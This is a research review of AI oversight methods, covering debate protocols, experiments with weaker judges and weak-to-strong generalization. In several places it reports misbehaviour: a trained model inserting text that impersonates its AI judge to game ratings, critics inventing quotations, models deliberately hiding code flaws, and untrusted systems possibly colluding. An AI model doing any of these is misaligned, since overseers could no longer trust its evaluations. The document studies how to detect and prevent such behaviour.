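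The proof for prover-estimator debate builds Bob's strategy from repeated calls to Alice's, so it doesn't cover the case where Bob is an older model. Bob would normally have to be a copy of the new model with extra computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he is close to his best reply each time she is updated. These extra updates add work to every stage of a chain.

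FBS debate doesn't require a new Bob for each model, but it needs many repetitions. Judging all 3,100 debates in the earlier example at five minutes each would take people about 260 hours for a single question, unless a model that predicts human verdicts did most of the judging.

### Whether the theorems apply to real questions

Nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether an AI that knows the answer could find such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect arguments to be stable when they draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or law. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, since one false step can invalidate them. The researchers suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

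Many claims about safety are more like proofs, in that one flaw can make them false. For example, an online shop protects its customers' orders only if none of the thousands of functions in its code exposes them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine applying prover-estimator debate to software by having Alice, the prover, offer a large set of overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one test. The tests would support a claim that the program behaves well in the situations they cover, but a flaw that a model had hidden on purpose would probably be outside those situations.

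There is also no proof that training would find the strategies in the theorems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that corrects Bob's estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. The procedure needs only a limited number of corrections, but each one requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training reaches a similar result. They could check Alice's average score for signs of failure, since it would stay below a known threshold if she often gave wrong answers to a well-trained Bob. But a high score alone wouldn't show that she was honest, because a poorly trained Bob could let her score well with false answers.

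All three protocols end with a human judgment, which their proofs treat as the truth, although one version of doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement between raters. Repeating a debate therefore doesn't correct a mistake that people make consistently.

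## Experiments on debate with judges weaker than the debaters

Unlike the proofs, experiments with people and language models can show whether real judges reach the right answer more often after a debate. Debate greatly improved judges' accuracy in some experiments and did not improve it in others. The experiments differ in what researchers withheld from the judge and what they compared debate with.

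### Judges who can't read the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate. It used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, and each defended one of two answers. The judge saw only the question, the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, served as both debaters and judges, so the judges were about as able as the debaters and lacked only the story.

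The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has read the story. They had the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model can learn to say whatever its rater will accept. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter.

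When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suspected this was because GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. Their analysis of the human sessions gave some support to the idea that skill matters. In 46 percent of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In 52 percent of the mistakes after consultancy, the adviser had obscured the evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do more often.

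A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used the same kind of questions, and again only the debaters and advisers could read the story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the one a judge seemed most likely to accept.

| Accuracy, in percent | Human debaters, human judges (2023) | AI debaters, human judges (2024) | AI debaters, AI judges (2024) |
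|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without help | Not measured | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 74 | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 84 | 88 | 76 |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5 percent, so debate closed about three-fifths of the accuracy gap between a judge with no help and one with the text. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as advisers did. In a tournament between different models, debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. That supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least where a genuine quotation can expose the lie.

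Both studies tested a gap in information. Khan and colleagues describe their judges as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and GPT-4-Turbo served as both judge and debater. Any of these judges could have closed the gap by reading a short story. Someone supervising a much more capable system might have all the relevant material and still not understand it.

### Judges who see the same material

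Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to gaps in capability in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using judges that were weaker language models than the debaters. The tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the adviser a random answer to defend. But the gains were smaller than in the tests with a hidden text, and debate didn't reliably beat having the judge answer alone.

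The comparison between debate and consultancy also depends on how the adviser's answer is chosen. In *open consultancy*, the adviser defends whichever answer it believes. If it is right 80 percent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 80 percent of the time. The same judge would score 50 percent if the researchers assigned the answers at random. A debate in which judges score 75 percent would therefore look much better than consultancy with random answers but worse than open consultancy. According to Recchia and colleagues, the 2024 study found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the adviser's preferred answer was wrong, which is when supervision is needed most.

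Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used open consultancy as their main comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all of which a computer could grade. The judge saw everything the debaters saw.

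The researchers scored judges on *macro-F1*, which averages a score for recognizing correct solutions with one for recognizing incorrect ones, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone, in percent: debater, judge | Gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7, 65.2 | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
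| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7, 59.0 | 1.4, could be chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2, 52.0 | −0.2, could be chance |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5, 28.8 | 15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5, 12.5 | 14.0 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't predict the gain from debate. The first two pairs have almost the same gap, about 9 points, but debate clearly helped only one of them. Debate helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct solutions than a judge who saw only the solution, which was true of three pairs. In those pairs, judges who read the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic, and most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was level with the judge or slightly worse.

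The judges in those two pairs also checked less when a critic was present. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own verification in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent. The judge instead summarized the critic's opinion without testing it, and debate does not protect a judge that does this, however good the arguments are.

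Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed no more than 6 percent of verdicts in the pairs that benefited. A solution followed by one objection is a two-turn game, much shorter than the long exchanges behind the PSPACE result. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairs are few, and that the puzzles were much harder than the programming tasks, so other differences in capability might explain the pattern.

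### Training debaters against a fixed judge

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and didn't learn from the verdicts. In the original proposal, the verdicts train the debaters, which gives them many chances to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the ratings, and *reward hacking* means learning to exploit mistakes in those ratings.

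The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the simplest version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge rated it. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge rated it. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in either version.

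Without Bob, Alice's ratings kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training she did this almost every time. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him, and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3 percent. The 2-point gain is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

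The debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default.

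They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. A rebuttal from Alice had made no difference with the stronger judge, but with the weaker one it raised her accuracy almost to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Longer debates may therefore help mainly when the judge can't work out the answer on its own, though Alice's rebuttals included accusations and text in capital letters as well as mathematics.

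### People and AI judges on the same claims

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about one of ten little-known scientific or technical subjects, such as mirror life. Judges chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the human participants to start with a false general belief about the subject.

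The study analyzed 507 human decisions across all conditions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. If debate had no effect, a change at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time (*p* = .028). Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group had started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve.

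| Judge | Accuracy before debate, in percent | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

The AI judges in the table gave their own first opinions, and most already knew most of the answers. To make the comparison closer, the researchers told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject, so that they started near 50 percent accuracy. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 percent, but it didn't significantly change the accuracy of the other three large commercial models. It didn't significantly help any of the three small open models, with or without the assigned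 beliefs. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast between people and models.

Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. With *weighted voting*, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it (*p* = .028). With equal votes, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, so weighting added about 3 points both before and after the debate. The researchers calculated these figures by reanalyzing verdicts they had collected for other conditions. Discussion among the human judges after the debate produced no further gain.

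Panels of AI judges didn't gain significantly from voting, and seven judges did no better than three. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When copies discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up a correct view more often than a wrong one (26 versus 18 percent in panels of three). In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up a wrong view more often. Carro and colleagues call their results on panels preliminary. The statements were fairly simple factual claims that the researchers wrote themselves, and experts didn't verify them.

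*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also studied people's prior beliefs and found a similar benefit. It recruited people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate. People with mainstream beliefs benefited most, and debate reduced overconfidence among the skeptics.

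### How far a judge can be pushed

A judge may also favor one side before anyone has argued. In their experiment on law, medicine and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. The average shift would take someone who began undecided to 83 percent confidence in the model's own answer without these arguments, and to 74 percent with them. The arguments made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

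More time didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question, or up to 16 hours each, researching the model's answers online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the model. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it, about as often as if they had simply agreed with the model. Research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

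*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied the style of debaters' arguments. Two AI systems accused different suspects in a detective story, and each of 369 participants judged one debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use technical jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to the first information given. Sometimes they rewrote the side that accused the real culprit, and sometimes the other.

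Across the four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30 percent of participants could say which side used the technique, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

Two features of the design may have made the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the empty jargon.

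Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories. That side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so some of the difference could come from one pair being easier to solve.

### Why the results conflict

Debate seems to help most when it gives the judge evidence they can't get any other way. Khan and colleagues' AI judges started near chance because they hadn't read the story, and a few genuine quotations could give them much of the information they needed. Most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges already knew the relevant facts, so debate could add little and could lead them to abandon a correct answer. The human judges in the same study didn't know the facts, and debate helped them. The two studies'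 results may be compatible, since their judges differed in what they had to learn.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline, and an adviser who has to lie half the time is easy to beat. Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap and still found gains, but only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors. Finally, training can produce a benefit that doesn't show up in a single test. Kenton and colleagues' critic raised peak accuracy by only 2 points, but it prevented most of the decline that followed when Alice trained alone.

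The evidence is less clear on how the benefit changes as the judge falls further behind. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best at intermediate gaps. They note that in the 2024 study by Kenton and Siegel's team, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or when judge and debaters were the same model. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested judges of different strengths with the same pair of AI advisers. When the advisers worked through their disagreement together, the weakest judge scored 6.3 percent higher than after a debate, but two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 percent lower. A weak judge may find an agreed answer easier to follow than a debate. But in a chain of overseers, two untrusted systems that agree might be colluding.

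### Whether the gap was wide enough

No experiment here tests a gap close to the unbounded one in the theory. The widest measured gap is between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles, and Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5 percent. Even with that gap, the judge could check an objection against a small grid. The gap between people and Claude Opus 4.5 may be larger, but nobody measured it, and an educated person could look up the disputed facts.

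A stronger test would keep one judge and replace the debaters with several generations of better models, on problems whose full solutions the judge can't follow. Khan and colleagues came closest by keeping the same judges and making the debaters more persuasive, but they did this by choosing the best of 16 arguments, which is a small improvement compared with a new generation of models. Elasky and colleagues cite a debate game scored with Elo ratings in which oversight succeeded less often as the stronger side improved. The experiments also didn't try to produce obfuscated arguments, so they don't show whether judges can cope with them.

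### When a model takes over as judge

In an overseer chain, people might judge the first debates and a trusted model the later ones. Good results with human judges don't show that it is safe to hand over to a model. A model may know more than the people it replaces and still handle arguments worse. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debates. A model judge may also share blind spots with the model it judges. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, unlike a person and a superhuman system. They add that their setup may be a fair comparison if developers do use each generation of models to judge the next.

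Adding copies of an AI judge is a poor substitute for adding people, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Reusing an old critic may not work. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that didn't train alongside Alice gave results no better than training without debate. Those runs didn't use FBS debate, which in theory allows an older critic.

Elasky and colleagues propose checking, before relying on a debate, whether the critic recognizes correct work better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both can change with every new pair of models, so a developer would have to repeat the checks at each stage, on problems of the relevant kind with known answers. People would have to supply those answers for any task that a computer can't grade. The training also takes longer. To keep the two players stable in the mathematics experiment, the model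 learned at a quarter of the usual rate, and only about half of its practice went into solving problems.

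## Weak-to-strong generalization, from GPT-2 supervising GPT-4 to later theory

In weak-to-strong training, the overseer labels examples and gets some of them wrong. Unlike a debate judge, it has no second AI system to point out what it misses. Developers hope that a stronger model trained on these labels will draw on what it already knows instead of copying the mistakes. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the stronger model outperforms the weaker model that labelled its training data.

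### Three training runs

Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, designed an experiment in 2023 to stand in for people supervising superhuman models. A small model took the place of the human overseer. For each task, they did three training runs:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
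3. They trained the same large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This is the strong ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

In a small side experiment, models named the object in a photograph. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, was right 56.6 percent of the time. A student built on a newer network scored 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor's score and the student's score with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42 percent. A PGR of 100 percent would mean that weak labels worked as well as correct ones, zero that the student only matched its supervisor, and a negative value that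 it did worse.

Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which nobody will have for work beyond human ability. Researchers can use PGR to decide which methods to trust, but a developer can't use it to check whether a particular superhuman model has learned the right thing.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that had not been trained as assistants. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

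### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination of models, but how much of the gap they closed depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20 percent even across very wide gaps, often above 50 percent for the largest students | Larger students recovered more |
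| Chess puzzles | Above 40 percent across some small gaps, near zero with the smallest supervisors | Larger students recovered less |
| Predicting which reply people prefer | About 10 percent, almost never above 20 percent | Little change |

On the language questions, which covered subjects such as science, ethics and the mood of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On the chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best next move, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles.

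The third task is the closest to real alignment work. In RLHF, developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then use its predictions to train the assistant. Weak supervision worked worst on this task, even across small capability gaps. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people preferred. They tested only how accurately the student predicted preferences, and an assistant trained to score well with such a reward model might still exploit its mistakes.

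Training for longer could also undo the gain. When the gap was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, because the student had started to learn the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest accuracy would have added 15 points of PGR compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels captured only about a third of the benefit.

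### Letting the student disagree

To discourage the student from copying errors, Burns and colleagues changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Ordinary training penalizes the student for departing from the supervisor's label. Their *auxiliary confidence loss* adds a penalty for departing from the student's own best guess, rounded to a definite yes or no:

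loss = (1 − α) × penalty against the supervisor's label + α × penalty against the student's rounded guess.

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30 percent probability that an answer is correct and the student gives 90 percent, which the method rounds to 100. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, training pushes the student towards 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100 = 82.5 percent. Ordinary training would push it towards 30. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the training target initially depends only on the supervisor's predictions and gradually gives more weight to the student's own predictions.

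The method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student. The student also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between supervisor and student was small, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also relied on knowing that half the answers were "yes", which the researchers used to set the cutoff for rounding. It is practical only when there are few possible answers.

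The extra term helps only if the student's own guesses are good. In the example, if the supervisor was right to doubt the answer, the student would become more confident in a mistake. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) tested the method in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using GPT-2 to supervise Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, PGR rose from 46 to 61 percent. But on BoolQ, another set of yes-or-no questions, the student's accuracy fell to 62.2 percent, below GPT-2's 64.9 percent.

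They had more success with a student that first estimates the probability that it can answer the question correctly. If the estimate is above 80 percent, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This raised accuracy on BoolQ to 68.6 percent, still far below the ceiling of 89.9 percent. The student learns to make these estimates from other questions with known answers, so the method assumes that this ability carries over to tasks nobody can grade.

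### Three small steps against one large one

Burns and colleagues also tested an overseer chain, mainly with chess, where plain training worked across small gaps and failed across large ones. The chain worked as follows:

1. The smallest model, trained on correct moves, labelled 50,000 puzzles.
2. A larger model trained on those labels and then labelled 50,000 new puzzles.
3. A still larger model trained on the second set of labels and labelled another 50,000.
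4. The largest model trained on the third set.

Only the first model in the chain was trained on correct answers. For comparison, the researchers trained the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. As the gap between models widened, accuracy stopped rising with direct training but kept rising with the chain, and the improvement was greatest for the largest students.

The chain helped much less elsewhere, with preliminary experiments finding only small improvements on the language tasks and none in predicting human preferences. Burns and colleagues found this unsurprising, because a wide gap hadn't reduced PGR in those tasks. But simple arithmetic suggests that a chain should help even when PGR stays constant as the gap widens. Suppose the first supervisor scores 40, the next three models could reach 50, 60 and 70 if trained on correct answers, and every student recovers 10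 percent of the distance between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. Direct training takes the largest model to 43. The chain takes the three students to 41, 42.9 and 45.6, because each supervisor is better than the last. If a chain brings no improvement, its later students must be recovering a smaller share than this example assumes. Perhaps a supervisor that has itself learned from weak labels makes mistakes that are easier for the next student to copy, though the experiments didn't test this.

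The chess result is direct evidence that small steps can beat one large step, but the conditions were favorable. The chain used three times as many puzzles in total. The models had no incentive to hide anything, and each move was either right or wrong. The researchers also already had models of many sizes. A developer who had to train smaller versions of a new model to fill a gap would need more time, because each version would have to finish training before it could label data for the next. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple chains could help in some settings but would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

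### Two ways the test may be too easy

The experiment replaces a person with a small model, and Burns and colleagues point out two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

A future model may find human errors easier to imitate than the students in the experiment found their supervisors' errors, because it will have read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say. Training it on human labels could then teach it to predict the person's verdict instead of giving its own best answer. The students had no such practice at predicting smaller models, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

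To test what would happen if the supervisor were easy to imitate, the researchers added its answer to every question, as either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match the supervisor by copying the answer from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary training, and from about 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence loss. Neither method would achieve much if superhuman models can predict their overseers this easily.

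The second difference is that the models' original training data already contained human-level answers. GPT-4 had probably read science questions much like those in the test, so a few weak labels could bring out what it had learned. Five correct examples in a prompt also brought the largest models close to the accuracy of full training on many tasks. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to reach, because no human text will contain examples of it. The photograph experiment gives some reassurance, since the newer network had never seen a label for any image before AlexNet supervised it, but it only tested naming objects, which people can already do.

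Overseers may also be able to judge only the easier cases. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. The labels were all correct, so the only problem was that they covered too few kinds of puzzle.

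### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student model trained to copy a teacher model can become more accurate than the teacher if what it has already learned prevents it from copying the teacher's mistakes. Suppose two parcels each weigh 10 kg, and the teacher estimates 13 kg for one and 9 kg for the other. The student has already learned that the parcels are identical, so it must give the same estimate for both. The closest fit to the teacher's estimates is their average, 11 kg, which is off by 1 kg, while the teacher's estimates are off by 2 kg on average.

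Theorists express this with the *misfit*, a measure of how far the student's answers are from the teacher's:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual.

With mean squared error, the teacher's error is (3² + 1²)/2 = 5, the student's is 1, and the misfit, or the student's disagreement with the teacher, is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. The student's error is 4 lower than the teacher's, which equals the misfit, so the residual is zero.

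Small changes to the example remove the gain. If the student can give each parcel its own weight, it copies the teacher's 13 and 9. It also copies the teacher if the teacher answers 13 for both, because the mistake is consistent. Disagreeing with the teacher can also make the student's answers worse. A student that answers 15 for both parcels has a misfit of 20, but its error is 25, so the residual must be at least 40. Developers can measure the misfit without knowing the right answers, but not the residual, and they need both to tell whether the student improved.

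Earlier proofs of this bound assumed that averaging two possible students always gives another possible student, which generally isn't true of modern classifiers. They also left the size of the residual unclear. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) analyzed averages over many training runs, removing the assumption and giving a formula for the residual. Many slightly different teachers could have led to the same student, and the residual disappears if the student gives the average of their answers. This average generally can't be calculated, but Xu and colleagues suggest approximating it by combining several teachers' labels. They proved that in one simple type of regression, a large enough student approaches the average on its own. Their analysis also favors students that make confident predictions, which fits the success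 of the confidence loss.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, describe the student as a filter. They divide its error into three parts: a mismatch between what the teacher and the student can represent, random error passed on by the teacher, and random error from the student's own training. The student learns the strongest patterns in the data first, so it can learn these from the teacher without picking up much of the teacher's random error. This filtering doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a human rater's preference for flattering replies.

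### Features the teacher lacks

A student can also learn to use information that its teacher can't. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied this with simplified image data. Some examples contain an easy clue to the right label, some a hard clue, and some both. Their weak model can use only the easy clues, so its accuracy on examples with only a hard clue is 50%, the same as chance. A strong model of the type they studied can, in principle, classify every example correctly.

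Suppose the task is to tell dogs from other animals in 100 photographs. Sixty show only the face, 30 show the face and tail, and 10 show only the tail. A teacher that recognizes only faces gets 90 right and guesses on the other 10, for an expected score of 95. Its labels for the 30 photographs with both features are correct, so a student trained on them can learn what a dog's tail looks like and classify all 100 correctly. Without those 30, the student would see only guessed labels for tails and would stay at chance on the 10 tail-only photographs.

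The proof depends on this overlap, which limits what a model can learn from an overseer's labels. The shopkeeper from the first section can't see whether her online shop exposes customers' orders. A model might still learn to recognize that flaw from her ratings if code with the flaw usually has visible faults too. But if the flaw mostly appears in code that otherwise looks excellent, the model would learn to treat it as a sign of good code. A model that hid flaws on purpose would avoid the overlap by keeping visible faults out of the flawed code.

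Even with enough overlap, the student can fail. With too little data, it memorizes irrelevant details of its examples and generalizes badly. With plenty of data, it first corrects the teacher's errors, but in Oh and colleagues' experiments, training it further until it matched every label raised its error back to near the teacher's. They also cite a proof by Wu and Sahai that in one linear model, a student can go from generalizing well to guessing at random.

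### When more labels destroy the gain

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that using a lot of labels from a weak model can be a mistake, even though developers can cheaply generate as many as they want. Unlike most theories, theirs starts with a teacher and student of the same strength, both linear models trained until they fit their data exactly.

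Suppose each model consists of 1,000 adjustable numbers. If the teacher labels 1,000 varied examples, the labels determine all of these numbers, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, the student copies only part of the teacher. It improves on the teacher if the part it misses contains more error than useful information. With very few labels, it misses too much useful information. The student therefore beats its teacher only when the number of labels is in a certain range, which depends on how noisy the teacher's training data were and how the inputs vary. Under some conditions there are two such ranges, and the student does worse than the teacher between them.

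When the student has more features than the teacher, either the limited number of labels or the student's limited size can keep it from copying the teacher's errors, depending on which limit is tighter. If labels are the tighter limit, adding too many removes the student's gain over the teacher. If size is the tighter limit, more labels help, but the student must be above a certain size to improve on the teacher.

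Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and others that found the same pattern in trained language models, which are far more complex than linear models. Beyond some point, more labels from the teacher made the student's advantage disappear, even when the student was much more capable. Burns and colleagues had already reasoned that a student with unlimited weak labels should imitate its teacher perfectly, which would give a PGR of zero.

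Improving a weak model's labels may be safer than adding more of them. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to improve them by comparing the weak model with its version from before alignment training. When the weak model writes a reply, the method favors words that alignment training made more likely. The strong model learns to write such replies and then to prefer them to its own. In the main experiments, models with 3 billion parameters supervised models with 7 or 8 billion. Scores on two instruction-following tests rose by about 16.5 percent on average compared with the larger models before this training.

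### The same student with two supervisors

Lang and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct comparison of two capability gaps, because Qwen-14B learned the same tasks from both GPT-2, a much weaker model, and Qwen-1.8B, which was closer to it in capability. The figures below are for ordinary training on weak labels.

| Task and supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy, in percent | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
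|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46 |
| Science questions, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 45 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 4 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 | 18 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 21 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 | 21 |

On two of the three tasks, PGR was almost the same for both supervisors, but recovering the same share of a wider gap leaves the student further from its ceiling. On science questions, the student fell 15.5 points short with GPT-2's labels and 5.3 points short with Qwen-1.8B's. On every task, Qwen-14B trained on GPT-2's labels was less accurate than the much smaller Qwen-1.8B trained on correct answers. For a developer deciding whether to trust a system, the remaining errors matter more than the share of the gap that training closed.

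The effect of the confidence loss also depended on the supervisor. On BoolQ, it raised PGR from 18 to 33 percent with the closer supervisor but lowered it from 4 to −11 percent with the distant one. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite on their language tasks, where the loss helped most when the gap was wide. A method that worked at one stage of a chain can therefore make the next model worse if the gap is different.

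Developers would also have to choose the number of labels, when to stop and the weight α without correct answers for the work they care about. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held out GPT-4 and about half the language tasks for the final tests. In a chain, developers would have to tune these settings on tasks with known answers and hope the settings carry over. If the next model is due soon, they may have to reuse the previous stage's settings.

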